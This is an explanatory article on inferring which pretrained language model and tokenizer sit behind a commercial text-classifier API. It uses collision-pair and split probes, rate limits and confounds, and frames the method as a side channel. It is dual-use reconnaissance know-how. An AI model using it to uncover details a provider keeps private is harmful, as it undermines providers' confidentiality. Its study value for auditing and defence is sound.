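# Identifying the language model behind a black-box text classifier from the way it tokenizes text

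## What a classifier API hides and why its tokenizer matters

A text classifier assigns text to categories, such as labeling a product review "positive" or "negative". Companies sell access to classifiers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a string over the internet and receive a score or a label. Many of these services use a pretrained language model, called the backbone, that a developer has adapted to the task. The provider doesn't have to name the backbone, and the customer sees only the input and the output.

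The backbone's tokenizer can still affect that result. Language models normally come with a tokenizer, which turns a string into the sequence of numbered pieces, or tokens, that the model takes as input. Tokenizers differ in how they split words and in which characters they drop or replace, and many are public. An outsider can therefore look for inputs that the known tokenizers process differently, send them to the API and compare the scores. Tokenizers are well documented, and researchers have demonstrated parts of this method on related systems, but no published experiment appears to have carried out the whole method using a classifier's scores.

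### From string to score

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a convenient example because *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the notes that accompany its code, documents each step of its tokenization. Suppose the input is "John Johanson's,". The tokenizer first normalizes the text by converting all whitespace to plain spaces and, in the "uncased" version of the model, lowercasing the letters and stripping accents, which leaves "john johanson's,". It then puts spaces around punctuation. Finally, it breaks each word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so that "johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. A vocabulary file assigns each piece a number. The surrounding program cuts the sequence off at a set length, at most 512 tokens for the released BERT models, and adds one marker at the start and another at the end.

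After tokenization, the classifier works with token numbers instead of the text itself. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the tokenizer is separate from the transformer, the neural network that processes these numbers. The network first uses each token number *i* to select row *i* of a table that holds one learned vector for every vocabulary entry. In the standard-sized BERT, each vector has 768 components. Successive layers then combine these vectors until the backbone produces a single vector *h* for the whole input.

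The classification head is a small layer that the developer adds on top. In the simplest two-way case it computes *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* that it has learned from labelled examples, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

With more categories, the head produces one probability per category, and Google's classifier script writes out these probabilities with one column for each.

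The score of a string *x* is *p*(*x*) = *g*(*T*(*N*(*x*))), where *N* normalizes the string, *T* splits it into tokens and numbers them, and *g* is the rest of the computation. The string affects the score only through its token numbers. Two different strings with the same token numbers (a collision pair, the subject of the next section) must therefore get the same score from a deterministic classifier. If the token numbers differ, the scores can differ too, but not necessarily by a visible amount.

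### Why fine-tuning keeps the tokenizer

Developers build on existing backbones because adapting a pretrained model, called fine-tuning, takes much less computation than pretraining one. Google reported that pretraining BERT took four days on 4 to 16 of its specialized processors, while reproducing any of the fine-tuned results in the original paper takes at most an hour on one such processor.

The benefit of that hour depends on the lookup table. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), a paper on machine translation, shows several ways to encode "Hello World" with one vocabulary. The split "Hell", "o", "world" becomes 13586, 137, 255, while "H", "ello", "world" becomes 320, 7363, 255. A translation model handles the two as completely different inputs. Replacing the tokenizer does far more damage. Number 137 means "o" in Kudo's vocabulary, but in another it might mean a comma or half of a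 Russian word. The network would still look up the vector it had learned for "o", and nearly every other row of the table would be mismatched in the same way. A developer can train new vectors for a new vocabulary, but this loses part of what the model learned in pretraining. The BERT notes advise English-language users that it is almost always better to start from the existing vocabulary and models.

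Apache OpenNLP, an open-source text-processing library, follows the same rule. Its documentation, *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, treats lowercasing as a property of the model. Uncased BERT and the sentence-embedding models derived from it require lowercasing, and cased models must not use it. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) describes a new tokenizer for a patent-text model trained from scratch, while two other patent models, both using the newer ModernBERT design, kept the released tokenizers unchanged.

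Fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights and adds a new head, so two sentiment classifiers built on the same backbone may score every review differently. Their tokenizer files will usually still be identical and public, which makes the tokenizer useful to an outsider trying to identify the backbone.

A tokenizer identifies a group of models, however, and the models in a group don't always have related names. Most of the recent encoders (models that turn text into vectors, the usual choice for classifiers) reuse BERT's original tokenizer, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the paper that introduced ModernBERT. ModernBERT uses a modified version of the tokenizer from OLMo, an open language model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo's tokenizer was a modified version of the one for an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, with extra tokens for masking phone numbers, email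 addresses and the like. Evidence for one of these three models will therefore tend to be evidence for the others. The second generation of OLMo instead borrowed its vocabulary from the tokenizer that OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes models that share ModernBERT's name and architecture but use entirely different tokenizers. The smaller models use the vocabulary of a Polish version of RoBERTa plus seven unused entries, for a total of 50,008, and the larger ones use a new vocabulary of 128,256 entries. A test that identified the smaller vocabulary could not distinguish the smaller Polish ModernBERT models from Polish RoBERTa. It therefore makes sense to treat a tokenizer and all the models that use it as a single candidate.

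### Three ways to split a word

Nearly all these tokenizers use one of three algorithms. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, teaches all three with the same toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5).

**Byte-pair encoding** (BPE) began as data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation systems could handle words that were not in their training data. Training starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. In the example in Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, the first merge is "u" + "g" (20 occurrences), followed by "u" + "n" (16) and "h" + "ug" (15). To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "hugs"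 starts as h, u, g, s. The first merge gives h, ug, s; the second does not apply; the third gives hug, s. Sennrich and colleagues give a similar example, in which merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

A character that never occurred in training has no number. The toy corpus contains no "m", so the tokenizer splits "mug" into the unknown token and "ug". The same unknown token replaces anything the vocabulary lacks. Byte-level BPE avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. Every character is a sequence of bytes, so every string has an encoding.

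WordPiece, BERT's algorithm, keeps its vocabulary but discards the merge rules. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the splitting rule as longest match first, meaning that the tokenizer cuts off the longest vocabulary piece that begins the word and repeats on what remains. The toy vocabulary in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* includes "hu", "hug", "##s" and "##gs", but not "hugs", so the tokenizer splits "hugs" into "hug" and "##s". Applying merges in the order they were learned, as BPE does, would have produced "hu" and "##gs", so two tokenizers with the same vocabulary can split a word differently.

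WordPiece produces the odd piece "##gs" because it scores each possible merge by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of its two parts' frequencies. This favours pairs whose parts seldom occur elsewhere. The pair "g" + "s" scores 5/(20 × 5) = 1/20, higher than "u" + "g" at 20/(36 × 20) = 1/36, even though "u" + "g" occurs four times as often. Google never published its training code, so this formula is Hugging Face's best reconstruction. The uncertainty matters little here, because a finished vocabulary and the longest-match rule determine how a word splits.

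WordPiece also discards more text when a word contains an unknown character. If any part of the word has no match in the vocabulary, WordPiece replaces the whole word with one unknown token, so an unmatched "m" in "mug" removes the "ug" too.

**Unigram**, which Kudo introduced in the paper with the "Hello World" example, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a large vocabulary and prunes the entries whose loss does least damage to the probability of the training text. Each surviving piece has a probability *p*(*x*ᵢ), and the probability of a split is the product over its pieces:

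*P*(**x**) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ)

The tokenizer chooses the split whose piece probabilities have the highest product. In Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, the piece frequencies add up to 210, with "un" at 16 and "hug" at 15. Splitting "unhug" into those two pieces gives 16/210 × 15/210, or about 0.0054. Splitting it into "u", "n" and "hug" gives only about 0.0009, because each further piece multiplies in another small number. For longer words, the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best split without listing every possible one. Kudo originally designed Unigram tokenization to sample varied splits during training, to make the model more robust, but in ordinary use the tokenizer takes the single best split.

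SentencePiece, which is often mentioned alongside Unigram, is a software library that applies either BPE or Unigram, so the name alone does not identify a model's algorithm. The library works on raw text and treats the space like any other character.

### Seven tokenizers compared

The table lists seven tokenizers that a classifier might use. The first five belong to encoders. The other two belong to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen, which are text generators, but a developer can add a classification head to them too.

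| Model | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Normalization | Unknown characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT uncased | WordPiece | about 30,000 | Lowercases, strips accents, removes control characters, puts spaces around Chinese characters | Whole word becomes the unknown token |
| RoBERTa | Byte-level BPE | about 50,000 | None | Bytes; no unknown token |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Unigram (SentencePiece) | 250,002 | Unicode compatibility folding (NFKC)* | Unknown token* |
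| DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram (SentencePiece)* | about 128,000* | Keeps case; Unicode compatibility folding* | Bytes or unknown token, depending on the software version* |
| ModernBERT | BPE, byte-level* | 50,368 | Unicode composition (NFC)* | Bytes* |
| Llama 3 | BPE, byte-level* | about 128,000 | None* | Bytes* |
| Qwen (to early 2026) | BPE, byte-level* | about 151,000* | Unicode composition (NFC)* | Bytes* |

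The entries with an asterisk come from general knowledge of the released tokenizer files, not from a cited work, and anyone building a test should confirm them in those files. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. NFC converts the second form into the first. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary equivalents.

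BERT's row is the best documented. The source code of *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a widely used tokenization library, shows that BERT's tokenizer first removes control characters, then isolates Chinese characters, separates accents from their letters and deletes them, and finally lowercases the text. By default, it strips accents only when lowercasing is on, but a developer can override this. These settings vary within the BERT family, and the multilingual cased version does no lowercasing, accent stripping or Unicode normalization.

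RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained with a better recipe, instead uses a byte-level vocabulary with no preprocessing. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that this vocabulary did slightly worse on some tasks, but the developers preferred it because it is universal. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, uses a Unigram tokenizer trained on raw text, as described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). *XLM-V* (2023) gives XLM-RoBERTa's exact vocabulary size.

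Hugging Face's course lists "DeBERTa" among the BPE models, which fits the first version, but DeBERTa-v3 switched to SentencePiece. *LiteToken*, a February 2026 study of wasted vocabulary entries, treats all Qwen models released by then as sharing one tokenizer, so the Qwen row may not apply to later releases.

The table suggests which differences are easiest to find. BERT uncased erases capitals and accents that the other six keep, and it replaces a whole word with an unknown token if one character is unfamiliar. The four byte-level tokenizers never need an unknown token, so they have to be told apart by their vocabularies and, in some cases, their Unicode normalization. This harder case will arise more often with newer candidates. BPE is the most common algorithm in the current models that Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* surveys, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026)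 finds that most current open models use either byte-level BPE or a SentencePiece tokenizer that falls back to bytes. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, so there are many strings that one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits. A few recent models read characters or bytes directly instead of using a fixed tokenizer, so the approach has no vocabulary to find in them.

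### What an outsider sees

How useful this is depends on how much of the score the API returns to the customer. Two companies that sell content screening document their output formats in detail, and a sentiment classifier could use any of those formats.

A numerical score reveals more than any other output format. The models in Fiddler's *Guardrails API Reference* return scores between 0 and 1, and the customer chooses the threshold that turns a score into a decision. One of these models gives an outsider ten separate scores per request.

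Lakera's *Guard Results API Endpoint* gives less detail, reporting one of five confidence bands from L1 ("Confident") to L5 ("Unlikely"). A separate endpoint decides whether to flag a text. A customer who calls only that kind of endpoint may learn only whether the text was flagged.

Suppose a change in how one word splits moves a sentiment score from 0.62 to 0.66. An API that returns two decimals shows the change. An API that returns one of five bands would hide it if one band ran from 0.6 to 0.8, and an API that returns only a label would return "positive" for both inputs if its threshold were 0.5. Five bands carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per answer, and a two-way label carries at most one. An outsider who sees only labels would have to find texts whose scores lie close to the threshold, where a small shift changes the label, and finding them takes queries.

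Queries are limited too. Fiddler's free tier allows two requests per second and 200 per day. Its reference page also lists a limit of 70 requests, per hour in one place and per minute in another, so using the day's allowance could take a few minutes or more than two hours. Either way, 200 requests are enough to send 100 pairs of inputs once each, or ten pairs ten times each if the scores fluctuate and need averaging. Paid plans raise the limits. The free tier also caps input length, at 4,096 tokens for two of its models, and returns an error for longer inputs. Because the cap is in tokens, the number of characters that fit depends on the tokenizer.

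### The tokenizer as a side channel

In computer security, a side channel is a leak that comes from how a system works in practice rather than from a flaw in its design. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to deployed machine learning models, which are surrounded by other components such as training data filters, programs that prepare the input, and output filters. They define a privacy side channel as existing wherever an attacker can probe those components to learn significantly more about the training data or users' queries than an equally capable attacker could learn from the model alone. Their examples of input preparation include tokenization and truncation.

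The backbone's identity is neither training data nor a query, so calling the tokenizer a side channel for it stretches their definition. The extension seems fair because the mechanism is the same. A component around the model responds to chosen inputs in a way that reveals something the provider meant to keep private. Their own experiments, which recover a tokenizer's vocabulary from the point at which input is cut off, are even closer to this use, and a later section covers them.

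Debenedetti and colleagues contrast their attacks with older, physical ones, in which researchers have recovered the weights or architecture of neural networks from power consumption, electromagnetic signals, timing and memory access patterns. Those attacks need physical access to the machine or fine-grained measurements of it, while probing a system's components only requires sending inputs and reading the answers. A classifier leaks information through the value of its score, regardless of response time or hardware, so shielding the machine or evening out its response times would not stop the leak.

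Debenedetti and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows which components a system uses and how they work. They justify this partly by arguing that many components have only a few standard implementations. Identifying a backbone requires only a list of candidates that includes the right tokenizer. The tokenizers of public models are easy to include. If a provider trained its own backbone and kept the tokenizer secret, as Debenedetti and colleagues report Anthropic did for its Claude chatbot at the time, that tokenizer would not be on the list, and an outsider could at best rule out the public candidates.

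## Pairs of inputs that one tokenizer cannot tell apart

Uncased BERT lowercases its input, so it converts "A Wonderful film" and "A wonderful film" to the same token IDs. A sentiment classifier that works from those IDs alone must give both the same score. If an API returns 0.981 for one and 0.977 for the other, and repeated queries show that the gap isn't random noise, the classifier can't be a plain uncased BERT, whatever its weights.

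### Why a difference counts and a tie does not

With normalization counted as part of *T*, the earlier formula for the score shortens to *f*(*x*) = *g*(*T*(*x*)), where *g* is everything after tokenization. If *x* and *x*′ are a collision pair, then *T*(*x*) = *T*(*x*′) and so

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*T*(*x*′)) = *f*(*x*′)

A real difference between the two scores therefore rules *T* out. This holds for any *g*, so the outsider doesn't need to know the number of layers, the weights or the training data. The test still works after fine-tuning, which changes only *g*.

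Equal scores do not rule out any candidate tokenizer. The hidden tokenizer may have mapped both strings to the same tokens, but the network may also have given different tokens the same score. The API may have rounded away a small difference, or the service may have cleaned the text before tokenizing it.

Some tokenizers have no collision pairs. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) describes a tokenizer as an encoder, which turns text into tokens, and a decoder, which turns tokens back into text, and calls it exact if decoding always restores the original string. An exact tokenizer can't give two strings the same token sequence, because the decoder would then have to return both strings from that sequence. The paper focuses on language modeling, where a collision loses information. In its example, two texts with a probability of 0.4 each share one token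 sequence, and a model trained on tokens can learn only that the sequence has a probability of 0.8.

Gastaldi and colleagues trace collisions in real tokenizers mainly to normalization (such as lowercasing, accent stripping or making whitespace uniform) and the unknown token.

A tokenizer that only merges bytes has neither problem. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) treats this kind of merging as lossless, with a decoder that recovers every input. The tokenizers of RoBERTa and Llama 3 are lossless in this sense, at least for text that fits in the context window. Qwen's tokenizer also merges bytes, but it applies NFC normalization first, so it does have collision pairs.

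Engineers also encounter collisions in work unrelated to secrecy. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) covers systems in which a small model drafts text for a larger one with a different tokenizer. One of its algorithms has to allow for different strings that become the same tokens, because converting a draft from one tokenizer to the other may change it.

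### Four pairs for a sentiment classifier

Four pairs are enough to separate most of the tokenizers in the earlier comparison:

- **Case pair:** "A Wonderful film" and "A wonderful film".
- **Accent pair:** "The plot is clichéd", with the "é" stored either as one character (number E9 in Unicode's hexadecimal numbering) or as a plain "e" (65) followed by a combining accent (301).
- **Width pair:** "A dull film", with "dull" either in ordinary letters or in full-width ones (ｄｕｌｌ), which East Asian text uses to match the width of its other characters.
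- **Symbol pair:** "A good film" followed by either the first or the second sign in Unicode's block of Egyptian hieroglyphs, on the assumption that neither sign is in the vocabulary of BERT or XLM-RoBERTa.

In the table, S means that the tokenizer should produce the same tokens for both strings and D that it should produce different ones.

| Tokenizer | Case | Accent | Width | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
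| BERT uncased | S | S | D | S |
| BERT multilingual cased | D | D | D | S |
| XLM-RoBERTa | D | S | S | S |
| Qwen, ModernBERT | D | S | D | D |
| RoBERTa, Llama 3 | D | D | D | D |

The two strings in the accent pair look identical on screen, but ordinary string comparison treats them as unequal, as Gorman and Pinter (2024) point out in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*. Uncased BERT merges them by deleting the accent, while XLM-RoBERTa and Qwen merge them by combining the letter and accent into one character. Variations on this pair need a letter that Unicode can also store as a plain letter plus an accent. Unicode doesn't treat Polish "ł" or Danish "ø" that way, so each has only one stored form, and BERT's accent stripping leaves both unchanged.

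The width pair tests whether a tokenizer applies NFKC, which uses what the Unicode Consortium's standard calls compatibility decomposition. NFKC converts full-width letters, the joined "ﬁ" and superscript digits, according to Apache OpenNLP's *Class NfkcCharSequenceNormalizer*. The BERT code in *tokenizers 0.22.2* uses only the narrower canonical decomposition and has no step that turns "ｄｕｌｌ" into "dull".

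The symbol pair, two hieroglyphs, tests whether a tokenizer uses an unknown token. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa should each replace both hieroglyphs with its own unknown token. A byte-level tokenizer keeps the hieroglyphs distinct, although their encodings differ only in the last of four bytes.

Documentation supports several of these entries. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings of 14 tokenizers, including NFC for Qwen 3 and no Unicode normalization for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. A software test for Qwen2, mirrored on GitLink, checks the NFC step with characters that come out differently under each of Unicode's four normalization forms. The XLM-RoBERTa row is less certain because it assumes that the model uses SentencePiece's default rule, which is NFKC with some extra handling of spaces. SentencePiece also offers a rule that lowercases text and one that changes nothing,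 and it stores the choice in each model's file.

DeBERTa-v3 should match XLM-RoBERTa on the first three pairs, but its result on the symbol pair depends on the software version. An outsider can check any pair without API queries by running both strings through a local copy of each candidate's tokenizer and comparing the token IDs. The results in the table are derived, not measured on a deployed classifier.

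### Striking out candidates

Suppose the hidden backbone is RoBERTa and the API returns these scores:

| Pair | Score of each string | Candidates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.981, 0.977 | BERT uncased |
| Accent | 0.212, 0.305 | XLM-RoBERTa, Qwen, ModernBERT |
| Width | 0.371, 0.094 | None that remained |
| Symbol | 0.954, 0.951 | BERT multilingual cased |

No further collision test can separate the remaining candidates, RoBERTa and Llama 3. Their tokenizers split words differently and have vocabularies of different sizes, but neither encodes two different strings as the same tokens, so no difference in scores could rule out either one. Distinguishing them requires evidence about where each tokenizer splits a string.

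RoBERTa is the easiest case for this method. If the hidden backbone were Qwen, the scores would differ on the case, width and symbol pairs, which would rule out XLM-RoBERTa and both versions of BERT. The scores would agree on the accent pair, but agreement rules out nothing, so Qwen, ModernBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3 would all remain.

If the backbone were uncased BERT, only the width pair would produce different scores, and that difference would rule out only XLM-RoBERTa. The tokenizer that merges the most strings is therefore the hardest to identify by strict elimination, because it mostly produces tied scores. A lossless tokenizer is never ruled out, because it keeps the two inputs in every pair distinct.

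Enough ties can still be informative. Suppose a classifier built on RoBERTa would return the same displayed score for one accent pair in ten. If such ties were independent, five pairs built on unrelated words would all tie by chance about once in 100,000 tries (0.1⁵). Five exact ties would therefore be strong evidence that the tokenizer merges the two forms of "é", or that a cleaning step merges them before tokenization. Testing more accent pairs would not distinguish these explanations, since both produce a tie every time.

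A pair that one tokenizer cannot tell apart is most useful when models with other tokenizers often respond differently to its two inputs. The best evidence on how often they do comes from changes like the one in the width pair. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, training data sources and starting weights but different tokenizers. Native speakers then rewrote simple multiple-choice questions in ways that alter tokenization, such as replacing letters with styled Unicode versions. The researchers measured the fraction of its original accuracy that each model lost, so a fall from 80% to 40% would score 0.5.

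On styled characters, 13 of the models lost between 0.51 and 0.61 of their accuracy. The exception, which lost 0.11, was the model with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual text generator. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to XGLM's use of NFKC. The models with the two tokenizers that apply only NFC, those of Qwen 3 and the multilingual model Aya, lost 0.57 and 0.58. This split between NFKC and NFC is expected from the width column.

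The experiment is limited as evidence about classifiers because the models completed text and the results are averages over many questions, not score changes on single pairs. Existing tokenizers also differ in several respects, as Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap between XGLM and all the others is large enough to make NFKC the likely cause. A classifier without NFKC would probably react to the width pair in most cases.

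The evidence on accents is weaker. Gorman and Pinter retrained a grammatical parser on a Hindi collection that stored the same letters in different ways. Making the storage consistent in the training and test text raised its score from 87.09 to 87.38 out of 100, which suggests that such differences often have little effect on average. But a single mark can sometimes matter a great deal. In another of their examples, adding a stress mark to the Russian word for "fall" made a translation system produce "grow".

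For this reason, a probe should put the change in a word that affects the score. For a sentiment classifier, "clichéd" and "dull" are better choices than the name of a café. The symbol pair is the weakest of the four. A byte-level model may have seen neither hieroglyph in training and may react to both in nearly the same way, producing a tie even though the tokens differ. Replacing one space between words with two should give the same pattern as the symbol pair, since BERT and XLM-RoBERTa should merge the two versions and the byte-level tokenizers should not. This change may also produce a tie when the tokens differ, because an extra space seldom changes the meaning.

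### When the score depends on more than the tokens

The argument holds only if the input affects the score solely through the candidate's tokens. A real service may add other steps, and each can cause a particular kind of error. The table lists the candidates that strict elimination would leave for five such systems, using the same four pairs.

| Hidden system | Pattern (case, accent, width, symbol) | Candidates left |
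|---|---|---|
| BERT uncased plus a character count | S D D S | BERT cased, RoBERTa, Llama 3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa plus a byte count | D D D S | BERT cased, RoBERTa, Llama 3 |
| BERT uncased averaged with XLM-RoBERTa | D S D S | BERT cased, Qwen, ModernBERT, RoBERTa, Llama 3 |
| BERT uncased after removal of all non-English characters | S D D S | BERT cased, RoBERTa, Llama 3 |
| RoBERTa after NFC cleaning | D S D D | Qwen, ModernBERT, RoBERTa, Llama 3 |

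In the first four rows, strict elimination removes a tokenizer that the service really uses.

A developer may combine the language model's output with measurements of the original text, such as its length. The score is then *g*(*T*(*x*), *c*(*x*)), where *c* counts characters or bytes. The accent pair's two-character form of "é" makes the text one character longer, so the score can change even if BERT's tokens don't. A byte count also changes on the width pair, because computers usually store a full-width letter in three bytes and an ordinary one in one byte. XLM-RoBERTa with a byte count would therefore produce the pattern expected of cased BERT.

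An outsider can check for this by changing the text's length in a way that the candidate's tokenizer ignores. Uncased BERT ignores extra spaces between words, so a score that rises or falls steadily as spaces are added suggests that the system is measuring the raw text.

A service that runs uncased BERT might also have a keyword rule that raises the sentiment score whenever the original text contains "wonderful" in lowercase. "Wonderful" and "wonderful" would then get different scores, which would wrongly rule out uncased BERT. Testing other words helps catch this error, because a keyword rule affects only the words on its list, while lowercasing affects every word. If ten other case pairs get identical scores, a keyword rule is a better explanation than a tokenizer that preserves case.

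**Several models in parallel.** Averaging two classifiers gives a score that depends on both sets of tokens, (*T*₁(*x*), *T*₂(*x*)), so a pair must collide under both tokenizers to guarantee a tie. Suppose a service averages uncased BERT with XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa distinguishes the case pair, and BERT distinguishes the width pair. The outsider would rule out BERT because of the case pair and XLM-RoBERTa because of the width pair, even though both are in use. The differences show only that neither tokenizer is used alone. Including combinations of tokenizers in the list of candidates avoids this mistake, but the list grows quickly, since seven tokenizers form 21 pairs.

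**Cleaning.** If the service first applies a cleaning step *C*, the score becomes *g*(*T*(*C*(*x*))), and the test applies to *T* and *C* together. Many cleaning steps only make more strings indistinguishable. Apache OpenNLP's NFKC converter is a separate component, so a developer can put it in front of any model. RoBERTa with NFC cleaning in front of it produces exactly the same pattern as Qwen. Strict elimination is still safe here because RoBERTa stays on the list, but an outsider who picked the matching row would choose the wrong family.

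Other cleaning steps can separate strings that the tokenizer would have merged. Some programs delete every character outside the basic English set, which turns the one-character form of the accent pair into "clichd" and the two-character form into "cliched". Uncased BERT would then receive different words and could return different scores. If the service cleans its input, a difference in scores rules out *T* only if any strings that *T* merges still have the same tokens after cleaning. Lowercasing text before it reaches uncased BERT meets that condition, unlike deleting accented characters. Because cleaning interferes with the method, a provider could also use it as a defence.

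The outsider's own software can introduce the same error. A text editor or programming library may convert the two forms of "é" into one before they are sent, and the classifier would then give matching results because it received identical text, whatever its tokenizer does. The outsider can avoid this by building the strings from their Unicode code points and checking the bytes sent.

The service may run a known tokenizer with unusual settings. For example, a configuration file on Hugging Face lists "bert-base-uncased" as its source but has lowercasing off, while a copy of the standard settings, also on Hugging Face, has it on. In the altered file, accent stripping follows the lowercasing setting, so it is off too.

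If the altered tokenizer keeps the standard vocabulary, its expected pattern is D S D S. The vocabulary has no capital letters, so "Wonderful" becomes an unknown token while "wonderful" does not. Gorman and Pinter report that, according to BERT's documentation, the uncased models were trained on text without accents. Both forms of "clichéd" should therefore become the unknown token, so the tokenizer again cannot tell the accent pair apart, though for a different reason. The pattern matches none of the five rows for standard tokenizers, but it does match the pattern for uncased BERT averaged with XLM-RoBERTa. An outsider who tested only the standard settings would rule out uncased BERT after the case pair.

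Gorman and Pinter add that it is often hard to determine how a pretrained model's developers prepared the text, even from a detailed description of the model. A careful test would therefore treat each plausible combination of tokenizer, settings and cleaning as a separate candidate. Fewer candidates could then be ruled out, because every added cleaning step gives another way to explain a tie.

### What a match identifies

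Even a perfect result would identify only a set of models with the same tokenizer. Uncased BERT has the same tokenizer as DistilBERT, a model trained to imitate it with half as many layers. Google's smaller versions of BERT range from 2 to 12 layers and share one vocabulary. A collision pair for one of these models is a collision pair for all of them, so the test can't reveal the backbone's size, depth or weights.

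Different types of model can split strings the same way. RoBERTa splits them as GPT-2 does, which generates text, and as BART does, which reads one text and writes another. RoBERTa numbers the tokens differently from GPT-2, but renumbering doesn't change which strings a tokenizer can tell apart. Meta's OPT models also use GPT-2's tokenizer, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, and the Pythia and MPT-7B-8k models use GPT-NeoX-20B's.

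Tokenizers can share an algorithm without sharing a vocabulary. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) groups RoBERTa, OPT, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 together as models with byte-level BPE tokenizers, although Mistral and DeepSeek each have their own vocabulary. It may be impossible to tell models in this group apart with collision pairs but easy to do so by how they split words.

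*A new lens on Tokenizer Quality* (2024) counted 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, an average of about 4.5 models per tokenizer. Identifying one of 58 equally likely models takes log₂ 58, or about 5.9, bits of information, but the tokenizer can supply at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7. These figures are only a rough guide to how much sharing to expect among classifier backbones, because the survey left out many models whose licenses restricted access to their tokenizers, and chatbots aren't a sample of the backbones that classifier developers choose.

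Outside knowledge can narrow the set of candidate models further. A developer building a sentiment classifier is more likely to choose RoBERTa than GPT-2, because RoBERTa's design suits classification. That is a judgment based on common practice, since the scores fit both models equally well. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* describes a similar limit for chat models.

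## Reading a tokenizer from the size of score changes

A split probe may separate RoBERTa from Llama 3, which collision pairs can't do. The probe contains a string that one candidate keeps as a single token and another breaks into several. The outsider measures how much the score changes when that string appears.

The API accepts only text, so the outsider can change the split only by changing the text. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of the open model Mistral 7B keeps "Hollywood" whole but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood". Suppose a second candidate has both forms in its vocabulary. Changing "a Hollywood ending" to "a hollywood ending" then replaces one token with three under Mistral's tokenizer, but one token with one under the other. The tokens change under both, so the score may change whichever model the classifier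 uses. If splitting a word usually moves scores more than swapping one whole token for another, a large change is evidence for Mistral. This may not hold for any given word, so the evidence is statistical, whereas a real score difference on a collision pair can rule a tokenizer out.

### How much a split matters

Researchers who run a model themselves can change the tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, re-split the text of 20 benchmarks at random into smaller pieces from each model's own vocabulary. On average, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. The loss varied widely between tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 67.0%, while OLMo's fell only from 71.0% to 67.0%, despite its larger average loss.

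Many splits would therefore probably leave a classifier's answer unchanged. A split probe may have even less effect, since it alters only one word and the hidden model was trained on that way of splitting it throughout. But a score can change without altering the answer, and accuracy would not register that change. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how a model that receives "ta" and "ble" has to rebuild the meaning of "table" in its own layers, which may explain why the effect can be small. The better a model does this, the less the split should affect the score.

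*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how training with a word split into several tokens, rather than kept as one, changes the probability a model gives that word. BPE and WordPiece stop adding pieces to the vocabulary at a fixed number, say 32,000. Pieces just before and just after the cutoff should be similar, but only those before it become single tokens. In a comparison of the two groups, small models gave a word's characters up to 17 times more probability when the word was a single token. At 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. These factors can't be converted into score changes, because they compare probabilities of producing a word, and a classifier only takes the word as input. They show that the choice of vocabulary affects what a model learns, and suggest that larger backbones may be less affected.

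Pawar and colleagues' study is closer to the classifier case, because one of its seven tasks, TREC, is to sort questions into categories. They gave each split word a penalty that was higher when its pieces were improbable in context, then compared the questions that each model classified correctly with those it got wrong. When they scored each question by its highest word penalty, the misclassified questions had significantly higher penalties for three of the four models. Across all tasks, the difference on this measure was significant in 17 of 28 combinations of task and model. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation. Tokenizers split rare words more often, and rare words may be harder for a model however they are split.

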